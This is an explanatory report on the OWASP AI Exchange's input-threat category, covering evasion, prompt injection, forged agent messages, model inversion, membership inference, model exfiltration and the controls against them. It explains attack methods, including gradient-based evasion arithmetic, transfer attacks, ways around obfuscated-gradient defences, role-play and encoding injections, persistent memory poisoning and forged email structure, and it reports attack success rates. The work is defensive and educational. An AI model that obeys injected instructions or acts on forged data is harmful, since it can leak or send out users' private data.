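# "Threats through use" in the OWASP AI Exchange: attacks by input, their controls and their place in the standards

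## What the category covers and how to decide which attacks apply

The AI Exchange is a free online guide to AI security that covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Its publisher is OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software. Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at the firm Software Improvement Group, started the guide in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide". According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, it took its present name a year later and became one of the foundation's flagship projects in March 2025. More than 170 authors edit it continuously. They have given up copyright, so anyone may copy the text without asking or giving credit. The guide has contributed to international standards on AI security. It is 383 pages long, according to the home page of OWASP's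 *AI Exchange*.

The guide uses a broad definition of an AI system, which includes large language models, linear regressions, sets of hand-written rules and lookup tables built on statistics. It sorts the threats to these systems into three classes. Development-time threats arise while engineers gather data and train or obtain a model; the usual example is poisoning the training data. Input threats reach a deployed model through inference, the ordinary use of the model, in which someone gives it an input and reads the output. The third class covers all other threats to a system in operation, such as the theft of inputs that other people have sent. OWASP called input threats "threats through use" until some time between August 2025 and May 2026, and OWASP's *Input threats* still lists the old name as an alias.

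An attack's route determines whether it belongs to this category, whatever the damage. For example, a competitor could steal a fraud-detection model by sending the service many thousands of transactions, recording the verdicts and training a lookalike on the pairs. This is an input attack. If the competitor instead breaks into the server and copies the parameter file, the copy is more exact, but OWASP treats the theft as a direct runtime model leak, which is outside the category. Copying the file from the engineers' development environment is a development-time leak. The distinction affects the choice of controls, because encrypting the file does nothing to stop a competitor who only queries the service, just as limiting queries does nothing to stop one who copies the file.

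OWASP also counts it as an input attack when the thief takes the input-output pairs from logs or intercepts them in transit, even though the thief never sends the model anything.

### The members of the class

Evasion means crafting input data so that a model makes a wrong decision. A small sticker can make a car's camera misread a traffic sign, and one well-chosen word can get a phishing message past a filter. OWASP lists five kinds. In zero-knowledge evasion, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In perfect-knowledge evasion, the attacker also knows its architecture and parameters, and partial-knowledge evasion falls between the two. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a surrogate (a similar or copied model) and then uses it on the target. Evasion after data poisoning relies on a trigger planted in the training data, so a development-time attack must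 have succeeded first.

Unlike evasion, which uses data, prompt injection uses instructions, so it applies to generative models, which take instructions. In direct prompt injection, a user's instructions make the model behave in unwanted ways, for instance by bypassing its safety training. In indirect prompt injection, a third party's instructions reach the model inside data that an application puts in the prompt. For example, a job applicant might hide white text on a white page telling the screening model to invite the applicant.

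Agent message structure manipulation applies to agents, which are systems whose models can take actions through software tools. The attacker forges, replays or alters the structured messages that pass between agents, their tools and the software that coordinates them, and doesn't need persuasive text to do so. For example, a malicious tool might return valid data with a changed recipient or file path, which the next component then acts on.

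Three threats in this category expose data. Disclosure in output means the model's output contains sensitive material from its training data or input. This can happen in normal use, without an attacker. Model inversion reconstructs training data by optimising inputs against the model's outputs. Membership inference works out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data.

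In model exfiltration, described above, an attacker steals a model by training a copy on its collected inputs and outputs. AI resource exhaustion covers inputs whose number, size or content makes a system slow, unavailable or costly. OWASP gives the example of a "sponge" input, designed to take as much computation as possible.

### How the names and the membership changed

Older copies contain different names and a shorter list. The table compares OWASP's *Threats through use* as of May 2024 with the PDF OWASP issued in August 2025 and the web page of August 2026.

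| | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the class | Threats through use | Threats through use | Input threats |
| Evasion | Member, three kinds | Member, three kinds | Member, five kinds |
| Direct prompt injection | Only a remark under evasion | Member | Member |
| Indirect prompt injection | Absent | Member | Member |
| Agent message structure manipulation | Absent | Absent | Member |
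| Disclosure in output | Sensitive data output from model | Sensitive data output from model | Disclosure of sensitive data in model output |
| Model inversion and membership inference | Member | Member | Member |
| Model exfiltration | Model theft through use | Model theft through use | Model exfiltration |
| AI resource exhaustion | Failure or malfunction of AI-specific elements through use | Failure or malfunction of AI-specific elements through use | AI resource exhaustion |

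Indirect prompt injection entered the category between May 2024 and August 2025, together with direct prompt injection. Before that, OWASP had probably listed it among the threats to running applications. In the August 2025 PDF, OWASP still labelled the two controls specific to prompt injection as controls "against application security threats", which looks like a leftover from an earlier classification.

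Agent message structure manipulation is much newer. It is missing from the 13 May 2026 copy of OWASP's *Input threats* but appears on the August page. A security assessment of an agent based strictly on the May list would therefore miss this threat. The section numbers have also changed. Model theft was 2.3 in May 2024 and has been 2.4 since the PDF. A contract or audit report that cites the Exchange should therefore give the threat's name and the date of the copy.

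### The decision questions

Most systems face only some of the nine threats, so OWASP narrows the list with a series of questions about the system. The answers show which threats apply in theory; whether a threat is worth treating is a separate judgement. The questions below follow OWASP's order and omit those that lead only to threats outside this class.

1. Is the model generative? If it is, direct prompt injection applies when an attacker can give the model input and the output could do harm, for example by offending, by giving dangerous information or by setting off a harmful function. Context matters a good deal here. OWASP asks whether it is really a problem if a user who wants the model to be offensive succeeds in getting offended.

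2. Does untrusted data enter the prompt? A résumé, a web page or an incoming email will do. If so, indirect prompt injection applies.

3. Who trained or fine-tuned the model? The answer mainly sorts out poisoning, which belongs to the development-time class. A supplier's model calls for checks on the supplier, and an organisation's own model calls for protection of its own training data. The answer also decides whether questions 6 and 7 arise at all.

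4. Does the model classify? Spam detection and fraud detection are typical cases, and a generative model that does such a job counts as well. If so, evasion applies.

5. Can the model trigger actions, and can any of them send data out? A yes adds no new threat to the list but raises the impact of those already on it. A manipulated model that writes to a database is one thing, and one that closes a watertight door on a ship is another. The worst combination has the name "lethal trifecta": an attacker's data reaches the model, the model can get at sensitive data, and it has some way to send that data where the attacker can see it. A link to an image on the attacker's server is enough, if the model can write the sensitive data into the link's address.

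6. Is the training data sensitive? For an organisation that trained the model, model inversion then applies, and so does disclosure in output if the output can contain such data. Membership inference applies only when the mere presence of a record gives something away, as it would in a training set made up of convicted criminals. Data that the system inserts into the prompt counts as training data for this question.

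7. Is the model secret, or open to evasion? Either is enough for model exfiltration to apply to a model that the organisation trained. In August 2025 OWASP asked only whether the model was intellectual property. The addition is sensible, since a stolen copy lets an attacker rehearse evasion in private. A model that anyone can download drops out, because nobody needs to steal it.

AI resource exhaustion has no question of its own. OWASP tells every organisation to guard against it.

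The written questions leave out one threat, agent message structure manipulation, which is also missing from the matrix meant to summarize OWASP's key threats. Yet OWASP states that the threat applies to both single agents and groups of agents, whenever a component trusts structured output from a tool. Anyone assessing an agent should therefore add an eighth question: does anything in the system act on messages from tools or other agents without checking them?

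### From applicable threat to treated risk

A threat that applies in theory may still not matter. OWASP's example is an agent vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in an organisation that worries only about leaks of company data. If the agent cannot send data to an attacker, the threat remains theoretical and needs no treatment.

For the threats that matter, the organisation estimates likelihood and impact. The factors for likelihood come from OWASP's rating method, the FAIR model (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) and ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard on managing security risks. They include how easily attackers can reach the system, how many potential attackers there are, what skills, tools and budget they have, how susceptible the system is, how likely they are to get caught, and the record of past incidents. Motive deserves the most thought because it can change with the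 setting even when the technology stays the same. A patient who sends in a photograph for a skin diagnosis has no reason to fool the model, but OWASP points out that the patient would have one if the diagnosis meant compensation from a restaurant.

Impact includes direct damage, such as a wrong decision or an outage, and its consequences, such as fines and loss of reputation. Organisations commonly plot likelihood against impact on a heat map and start with the risks that are high on both.

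The organisation then decides whether to mitigate each risk with controls, transfer it to somebody else, avoid it by changing the plan, or accept it. OWASP names insurance and outsourcing as ways to transfer a risk. It also names transfer learning and federated learning, but these are ways of training a model, and neither by itself makes another party bear the loss.

The organisation should separately decide who is responsible for each threat. By default, whoever builds and deploys the system is responsible. When a supplier hosts the model, OWASP recommends dividing the controls in a written responsibility matrix and then verifying, for example by audit, that the supplier does its part. If the supplier will not explain its protections, the customer can accept the risk, add its own protections, or use another supplier. For the threats it remains responsible for, the organisation weighs the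 cost of each control against how much it helps, and begins with the highest risks and the cheapest effective controls.

Since August 2025, OWASP has included a rule for deciding when this work is finished. A system is secure enough when the organisation can transfer, avoid or accept every risk it has identified. The organisation may accept some risks at once and others only after controls have reduced them to an acceptable level.

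This rule concerns decisions and sets no threshold, so two organisations with identical systems can stop at different points and both satisfy it. An outside reviewer therefore cannot judge from the system alone whether the work is complete, and needs the record of which risks the organisation found, what it did about each, who accepted the remaining risk and on what evidence. OWASP tells organisations to keep such a record and notes that the EU's AI Act makes it mandatory. The rule also covers only identified risks, so an organisation can satisfy it while missing a threat that the questions did not cover.

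Which attacks apply can also change as the system does. OWASP warns that changing a model, prompt, tool or detection threshold can invalidate earlier test results, and advises recording their versions together and retesting after each change.

### Example A: a spam filter behind an API

An organisation has trained a spam filter on the private mail of its staff. It sells access to the filter through an API, which customers' programs use to submit messages and get back a verdict with a confidence score. The filter is a classifier with no language model, and the organisation runs it on its own servers.

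Four of the nine threats fall away.

- Direct prompt injection is out because the filter takes no instructions. A message that orders it to ignore its rules is only more words to score.
- Indirect prompt injection is out for the same reason: there is no prompt into which anyone's data could go. Rebuilding the filter on a language model would bring both forms back.
- Agent message structure manipulation is out because no agents or tools exchange messages.
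- Disclosure in output is out because a verdict and a number cannot carry a sentence from somebody's mail.

Evasion applies and belongs at the top of the list. The filter is a classifier, anyone who can buy access can test messages against it, and spammers profit from every message that gets through. OWASP uses spam as an example of when evasion is worth an attacker's effort. Evasion after data poisoning also needs attention, because outsiders wrote some of the mail that the staff received and so contributed to the training data.

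Model inversion applies because the training data is sensitive. Membership inference also applies, because revealing that a particular private message was in the training set could cause harm. It would confirm that a member of staff had sent or received the message, so an outsider holding a supposedly leaked letter could use the attack to check whether it was real.

Model exfiltration applies even if the organisation thinks its filter contains no trade secrets, because the filter is open to evasion and spammers could practise on a copy unobserved. AI resource exhaustion always applies. The full list for A is evasion, model inversion, membership inference, model exfiltration and AI resource exhaustion.

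The organisation is itself responsible for all five, since it both trained the model and runs it, but they are not equally urgent. Many potential attackers have an obvious motive for evasion. Fewer people would be interested in reconstructing staff mail, but the harm could be serious, so the organisation should test how much the filter reveals before anyone accepts that risk.

### Example B: an email assistant on a supplier's model

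A different organisation gives its employees an assistant that summarises their mail and drafts replies. The assistant runs on a large language model that a supplier trained and hosts, and the organisation has not fine-tuned the model. The assistant can read an employee's whole mailbox and send mail without the employee's prior approval.

Indirect prompt injection is the main threat. The assistant reads incoming mail, which anyone who knows an employee's address can send. All three parts of the lethal trifecta are present: the assistant reads the attacker's text, has access to private data in the mailbox, and can send that data out. Likelihood and impact are both high, and the organisation cannot responsibly accept this risk as it stands.

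Direct prompt injection also meets both of OWASP's conditions, because employees type instructions and the assistant can act on them. But an employee gains little by tricking the assistant into revealing or sending mail, because they could already do both by hand. If the assistant has no more rights than the employee and its prompt contains no secrets, the organisation could reasonably accept this risk.

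Disclosure in output applies even though the organisation trained no model, because the mail that the assistant puts in the prompt counts as training data for this purpose. A summary for one recipient might include a confidential detail from a message meant for another. Agent message structure manipulation applies under the added eighth question, because the assistant relies on structured data from its mail tools and a forged field could change who receives a message. AI resource exhaustion always applies, and with a paid model the first sign may be a higher bill.

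The excluded threats are these.

- Evasion is out because the assistant summarises and drafts, and makes no classification that an outsider would gain by distorting. If employees started using it to flag phishing, evasion would return.
- Model inversion and membership inference are out because the training data is the supplier's. OWASP also rates both as typically "low to zero" risks for generative models.
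- Model exfiltration is out because the model is not the organisation's to lose. Protecting it is the supplier's concern.

The final list for B is therefore indirect prompt injection, direct prompt injection, agent message structure manipulation, disclosure in output and AI resource exhaustion. The supplier handles some of the protection, such as training the model to resist manipulation and securing the servers it runs on. But under OWASP's division of responsibilities for hosted models, the customer is still responsible for securing the application, the prompts, the data it retrieves and the permissions of the tools. The organisation chose to let the assistant send mail without being asked, and no assurance from the supplier covers that choice.

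The lists for A and B share only resource exhaustion. With a single checklist, each team would spend money on four threats it does not face.

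## Attacks that search by repeated queries, and the controls against them

Evasion, model inversion and model exfiltration usually take many attempts, and so does membership inference when the attacker has many records to check. The attacker sends an input and uses the answer to choose the next one. A long search gives the defender a chance to slow the attacker or notice the attack while it is happening. An attacker who can search on another model avoids most of these controls.

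### How an attacker finds an evasive input

An attacker who has the model's parameters has the easiest job. Engineers train a neural network by computing a loss, a number for how wrong its answer is, and then the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They use the gradient to adjust the parameters. An attacker can instead compute it for the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack of a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

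η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The sign function reduces the gradient to +1 or −1 for each feature of the input, and ε sets the size of the change. The attacker adds η to x, which moves each feature by at most ε in the direction that increases the loss.

Suppose a linear spam filter computes a score from 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and blocks a message if the score is above zero. A spam message scores 0.4. The attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises the others by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so all 1,000 lower it by 0.5, to −0.1, and the message gets through. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.016. Changes chosen as the attacker chose them move the score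 by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each change, m the average size of a weight and n the number of features, so with enough features even tiny changes can flip a decision.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used the method to make a simple classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. They argued that deep networks also fail because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this with measurements that showed more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear case therefore explains the arithmetic of the attack, but probably not all of why deep networks fail. The attack still works on them, and stronger versions such as projected gradient descent (PGD) repeat it in many small steps.

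Without the parameters, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's answers. If the service returns a score, the attacker can send two inputs that differ slightly in one feature and compare the scores. Repeating this for each of 1,000 features takes about 1,000 queries per gradient estimate, though better methods need fewer. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that gets the desired label and move it step by step towards the one they want to send, keeping only the steps that leave the label unchanged. A spammer also has to work with whole words and cannot change a feature by an arbitrary 0.05, which narrows the search but doesn't prevent it.

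### Searching on a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for a working input on a surrogate model and sends the target only the finished input. The surrogate may be a downloadable model for the same task, a model the attacker trained, or a copy of the target. OWASP notes that even another closed service can be useful if its rate limits or detection are weaker than the target's. An attacker who has partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture or training data, can build a better surrogate.

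Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well attacks transfer between 20 image-recognition networks. The average success rate ranged from 68% against SqueezeNet1_1, a small network, to 87% against RegNet_X_32GF, a large one. Simpler networks were harder to fool, but attacks prepared on them generally transferred better, so an attacker doesn't need a large surrogate. The exact percentages call for some caution, because transferred PGD attacks succeeded more often when they aimed at one particular wrong label (75%) than when any wrong label would do (46%), although the second task should be easier.

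OWASP states that transfer is more likely when the surrogate closely resembles the target, but Klause and Bunzel found no consistent correlation between similarity and success. A decision tree that used similarity scores and layer counts did predict success well for some types of attack. A defender therefore shouldn't count on an unusual architecture for protection.

A defender also cannot test against every possible surrogate. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that full coverage is computationally infeasible and propose testing at least three surrogates, with at least one similar to the target and at least one dissimilar. They measure similarity by centered kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how alike two networks' internal activations are on the same inputs. For image networks, they suggest a score of at least about 0.55 for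 a similar surrogate and at most 0.35 for a dissimilar one. They do not report trying the procedure, and a text filter would need its own thresholds. Using several surrogates chosen this way is still more informative than attacking the target through one convenient surrogate.

### Inversion, membership inference and exfiltration

Model inversion uses the same kind of search to learn about the training data. To attack a face-recognition model, the attacker picks a person's label and submits a random image. They alter the image slightly, resubmit it, keep the changes that raise the model's confidence in that label, and repeat. The image gradually comes to resemble what the model learned about that person. It can come close to a real photograph if the model has overfitted, meaning it has stored details of individual training records as well as general patterns.

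In membership inference, the attacker submits a record and compares the model's confidence with its confidence on similar records that were certainly not in the training data. Unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. One query may be enough for a known target, but testing a long list of people takes many.

OWASP gives no study or figure to support its "low to zero" rating of both attacks for generative AI. The rating is also in tension with OWASP's warning elsewhere in the guide that models with excessive capacity memorise more of their training data, since generative models are among the largest. The rating is best treated as a starting assumption. It is least safe for a model that an organisation has fine-tuned on a small set of sensitive records, and the organisation should run the attacks on such a model before relying on the rating. Even if the rating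 is right, the training data may still leak, as OWASP considers generative models more likely than others to reveal sensitive data directly in their output.

Model exfiltration works as in the earlier example of the copied fraud-detection model. To make a good copy, the attacker needs inputs that cover the range of cases the target handles. The attacker can then test the copy by comparing its answers with the target's on inputs kept out of training. OWASP considers such copies good enough for rehearsing evasion attacks, but usually too rough for attacks that need a detailed replica.

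The largest case with published numbers concerns language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
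|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

This is Anthropic's own account, and the company uses it to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Anthropic attributes the campaigns based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. The operational details are useful whoever was responsible. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which need not look excessive for a single customer. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

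### The six shared controls

OWASP recommends six controls against input threats in general. How much they help depends largely on how many queries an attack needs, and OWASP gives rough estimates of that number.

| Attack | Queries to the target |
|---|---|
| Evasion or model inversion, no knowledge of the model | Thousands |
| Evasion or model inversion, full knowledge | About a tenth as many |
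| Adversarial patch (a small, visible change such as a sticker) | Tens |
| Transfer attack | None during the search |
| Membership inference | One to many |
| Model exfiltration | Grows with the diversity of possible inputs |
| Prompt injection or extraction of sensitive data | Dozens to hundreds, or one ready-made input |

The estimate for full knowledge may be too high, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can run the whole search on their own computer and send the target only the final input.

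MONITOR USE means logging who used the model, when, with what input and output, and on which model version, and looking for suspicious patterns. It is most useful against attacks that unfold over days, such as inversion and exfiltration, because the organisation still has time to suspend an account. It fails when nobody acts on the alerts, when the logs are incomplete, or when privacy law requires the organisation to delete them too soon. The logs are also a risk because they contain the input-output pairs that a thief needs to copy the model.

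RATE LIMIT restricts how many queries each user, or all users together, can send in a given period. This slows every attack that depends on experimentation. In OWASP's example, an attack of 10,000 queries at one a minute takes about 167 hours, or a week. But an attacker with 50 accounts can send 50 queries a minute and finish in 3.3 hours. With the 20,000 accounts of the proxy network described above, half the accounts would each need to send only one query. A total cap of ten queries a minute raises the time to at least 16.7 hours, however many accounts the attacker has. But honest users share that cap, so an attacker who uses all of it locks them out. The delay helps little unless someone is watching for the attack in the meantime, and rate limiting does nothing against a transfer attack.

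MODEL ACCESS CONTROL lets only identified and authorised users query the model. This reduces the number of possible attackers for every attack in the table, and lets the rate limit and the monitoring be tied to an identity. Identity checks at sign-up make the 50 accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. The control fails against insiders, stolen accounts and, in a commercial service, anyone willing to pay.

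ANOMALOUS INPUT HANDLING flags inputs that differ greatly from the training data. For text, the system might measure the distance between numerical representations of the message and of known messages. The organisation tests the detector on normal traffic and sets the threshold to keep false alarms tolerable. The control can expose exfiltration that uses artificial inputs to cover unusual cases, and sometimes adversarial patches. It often fails against other evasion attacks, because the attacker keeps the input close to a normal one.

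UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING means looking for patterns across many inputs. A run of nearly identical inputs with steadily rising confidence suggests evasion or inversion, while inputs that cover the whole range of cases evenly suggest exfiltration. OWASP recommends comparing all inputs within a time window, since an attacker can put unrelated requests between the probes. Attackers can also spread the series over many accounts, and Anthropic responded to this by searching for signs of coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Researchers and customers who test the service systematically will set off false alarms.

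OBSCURE CONFIDENCE removes the model's confidence scores from the output or makes them less precise. In the worked case above, changing one feature moved the score by 0.0005, so an attacker who sees scores rounded to two decimals usually learns nothing from that change. The control slows evasion, inversion and membership inference, and makes copying less efficient. But an attacker can still find how far an input has to change before the label flips, which is a rough measure of confidence. Searches that use only labels still work, but they need more queries.

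For transfer attacks, OWASP drops three of the six controls (RATE LIMIT, UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING and OBSCURE CONFIDENCE) and adds those that stop attackers from stealing or copying the model. The added controls help only if the attacker needs a copy, and a public model for a similar task may work just as well.

### Controls built into the model

If the attacker can search elsewhere, the model has to withstand the finished input. Researchers have proposed many defences for this, but a good number only appeared to work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, although the inputs that fool the model still existed. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially.

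"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes a technique for each way of hiding the gradient. If a defence cleans the input in a step that has no usable gradient, the attacker runs that step as normal but computes the gradient as if the step changed nothing. If a defence changes the input randomly, the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes. If a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through the chain.

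Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence may rely on hidden gradients. For example, attacks without the gradient work better than attacks with it, or unlimited changes to the input still don't always succeed. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass the whole checklist and still owe its apparent strength to hidden gradients. A convincing test therefore needs an attack designed for the particular defence.

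OWASP is inconsistent about gradient masking. It calls the technique fragile when used alone, but lists it among the remedies under EVASION ROBUST MODEL, the control for choosing a resistant design. It also names k-Winners-Take-All, a design that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. That defence has an accuracy under attack of 7.40% on the public leaderboard RobustBench.

TRAIN ADVERSARIAL has held up best. Engineers generate adversarial inputs during training and teach the model the correct answers to them. Formally, they look for the parameters that solve

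min_θ E[ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no element of δ larger than ε

The inner part of adversarial training finds the most damaging permitted change δ to each input, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average damage. Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training did not hide gradients. In their tests, one adversarially trained model still classified 47% of attacked images correctly.

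The figure has since improved. RobustBench tests models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. The leading model classifies 93.68% of unaltered photographs and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. An ordinary model scores 94.78% and 0%. The best published defence on this simple task therefore fails on about one attacked image in four, and its developers used 300 million synthetic images to achieve that result.

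Average results are worse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. Adversarial training lowered normal accuracy by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. About half of the comparisons used only a similar architecture; for exact matches alone, the range was 4 to 14 points. On ImageNet, a larger and more realistic set of photographs, average accuracy under attack was 46.69%, even though the permitted change was half as large.

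All these figures apply to one type of change up to a fixed size. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing in an earlier benchmark of nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless the supplier states the attack, the permitted change and the loss of accuracy on normal inputs.

INPUT DISTORTION adds noise to each input, smooths it or compresses it to try to disrupt an attacker's carefully tuned changes. Athalye and colleagues reduced two defences of this kind to 0% accuracy on ImageNet. Distortion is more promising for detection, where the system runs the model on both the original and the distorted input, and a large difference between the answers suggests an attack. OWASP includes this method in EVASION INPUT HANDLING, which examines inputs one at a time and can therefore catch transferred attacks.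 An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both it and the model.

ADVERSARIAL ROBUST DISTILLATION trains a second model on the softened scores of the first, so that small changes in the input have less effect. OWASP warns of doubts about its effectiveness and cites Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper *Defensive Distillation Is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, so it is a poor choice as a main defence.

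SMALL MODEL protects the training data because a model with less capacity can memorise fewer individual records. This can conflict with resistance to evasion, since the leading models on RobustBench are very large. But the smaller networks in Klause and Bunzel's experiment were harder to fool with transferred inputs, so an organisation has to measure both effects on its own model.

MODEL WATERMARKING can help prove theft but doesn't prevent it. Typically the owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs and later tries those inputs on a suspected copy. This works well for a stolen file but less well for exfiltration, because the thief probably never sent the secret inputs and so never copied the answers. Newer methods tie the watermark to ordinary inputs to get around this.

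### Choosing controls for Example A

The cheapest effective step for the organisation in Example A, which sells access to its spam filter, is to stop returning an exact confidence score. Returning only a verdict, or at most three broad confidence bands for customers who want to set their own threshold, hinders evasion, inversion and membership inference.

Rate limits will protect less than the arithmetic above suggests. A business customer may legitimately check 10,000 messages a day, so an attacker with one such account could complete a 10,000-query search in a day without exceeding any limit. A total cap of ten messages a minute would make the service useless. The organisation should still verify customers' identities and set each limit to suit that customer's normal mail volume, because this makes additional accounts harder to obtain and helps against resource exhaustion. Limits on message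 size and computing time cover the rest of that threat.

Detection across a series of inputs matters more, but similarity alone is a bad signal here because newsletters and spam campaigns produce thousands of almost identical messages. A better signal is a series of small edits to one message that ends when the verdict changes from spam to clean. The organisation should look for this pattern across accounts. It needs logs to do so, and should keep them only briefly and protect them well because they contain customers' mail.

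These controls do not stop a spammer who practises on another filter. To counter that, the organisation should add correctly labelled examples of reworded spam to the training data and test each release with inputs prepared on at least three surrogate filters. It should also measure how many legitimate messages the hardened filter wrongly blocks, since customers may mind that more than some extra spam. It should check the training mail for poisoned data as well, because an attacker who has planted a trigger can evade the filter at the first attempt.

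To protect the staff's mail, the organisation should remove the most sensitive messages before training and use the smallest model that filters well enough. It can then test the filter with membership inference, comparing the filter's scores for training messages with its scores for similar staff messages left out of training. If the scores clearly differ, the organisation should retrain the filter before selling access to it.

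Exfiltration is the hardest of the five threats to control. A customer can train a copy of the filter on its verdicts for the customer's own ordinary mail, without sending any suspicious queries. The organisation can forbid this by contract and perhaps add a watermark, but it should accept that copies may exist and judge the filter by how well it resists attacks developed on them. It can postpone distillation and input distortion, because the evidence for them is weak and comes from work on images.

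## Attacks that one input can carry out, and the controls against them

Prompt injection often takes only one try, because attackers can reuse inputs that have worked elsewhere. OWASP acknowledges that rate limits do not affect such attacks. In an indirect injection, the attacker may never query the system, for example when they send an email that someone's AI assistant later reads. A single request can also leak confidential data or run up a large bill. The controls therefore have to work on the individual input or limit the harm that one bad answer can do.

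### Why the model mixes up instructions and data

Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its query. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the user's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* why the same solution doesn't work for language models. Natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates commands from data. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it has learned in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

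Even a perfect reader could not always recognise an injection from the text alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains an instruction to send a report to a certain address. The assistant should treat that instruction as content if the user wanted a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user told the assistant to carry out the document's instructions.

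### How the attacks work

OWASP compares direct prompt injection to social engineering. The attacker may give the model a role to play, claim that its rules no longer apply, disguise the request in an encoding or another language, or split it into harmless-looking parts. Some of these methods create a conflict between the model's helpfulness and its safety training. Others use a form of input that the model can process but its safety training didn't cover. The attacker can also work gradually over several turns. An agent that refuses at first may comply by the tenth turn, and a filter that checks each message separately will miss this.

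Indirect injection can outlast the session it arrives in. The attacker's text may sit in a shared document until an agent retrieves it, or take effect only when the user makes a certain request. Chang and colleagues describe an agent that saves a malicious rule to its memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the rule as trusted guidance, so a defence that restricts only untrusted sources no longer covers it.

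Agent message structure manipulation requires only false data that the system takes for genuine, not instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls only the body of an email can make a model see a second email from a trusted colleague. The mail software reads the message correctly, but the model mistakes part of the body for message structure. The paper classifies this as indirect prompt injection, though the attack fits OWASP's description of message manipulation at least as well.

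They tested both kinds of attack on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Without added defences, 0.2% of 935 injected instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks with forged data. A low success rate for prompt injection, as reported by a supplier, is therefore no evidence that its model resists forged data.

OWASP recommends signing messages between agents, rejecting replayed ones and checking each against a strict format to protect against forged messages. These controls stop an outsider who alters a message in transit, but they would not stop the forged email, because a genuine tool delivers the attacker's text in the correct field. Adding an unpredictable suffix to the field names, so that the attacker could not copy them, reduced the success rate to 28.7%.

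### Layer 1: model alignment

OWASP arranges the controls against prompt injection in seven layers and considers none of them sufficient alone. The first layer is model alignment, which means training the model to resist manipulation and telling it to do so in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). OWASP says models remain easy to mislead despite these measures.

That claim is now too sweeping for the best models. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that about 0.05% of direct attacks by its automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For indirect attacks, the average success rate was between 2.94% and 3.77% across the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

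Success rates vary greatly with the attack and the setting. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it, and between 11.1% and 23.2% of them succeeded against five undefended models. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Against an agent that operates a screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

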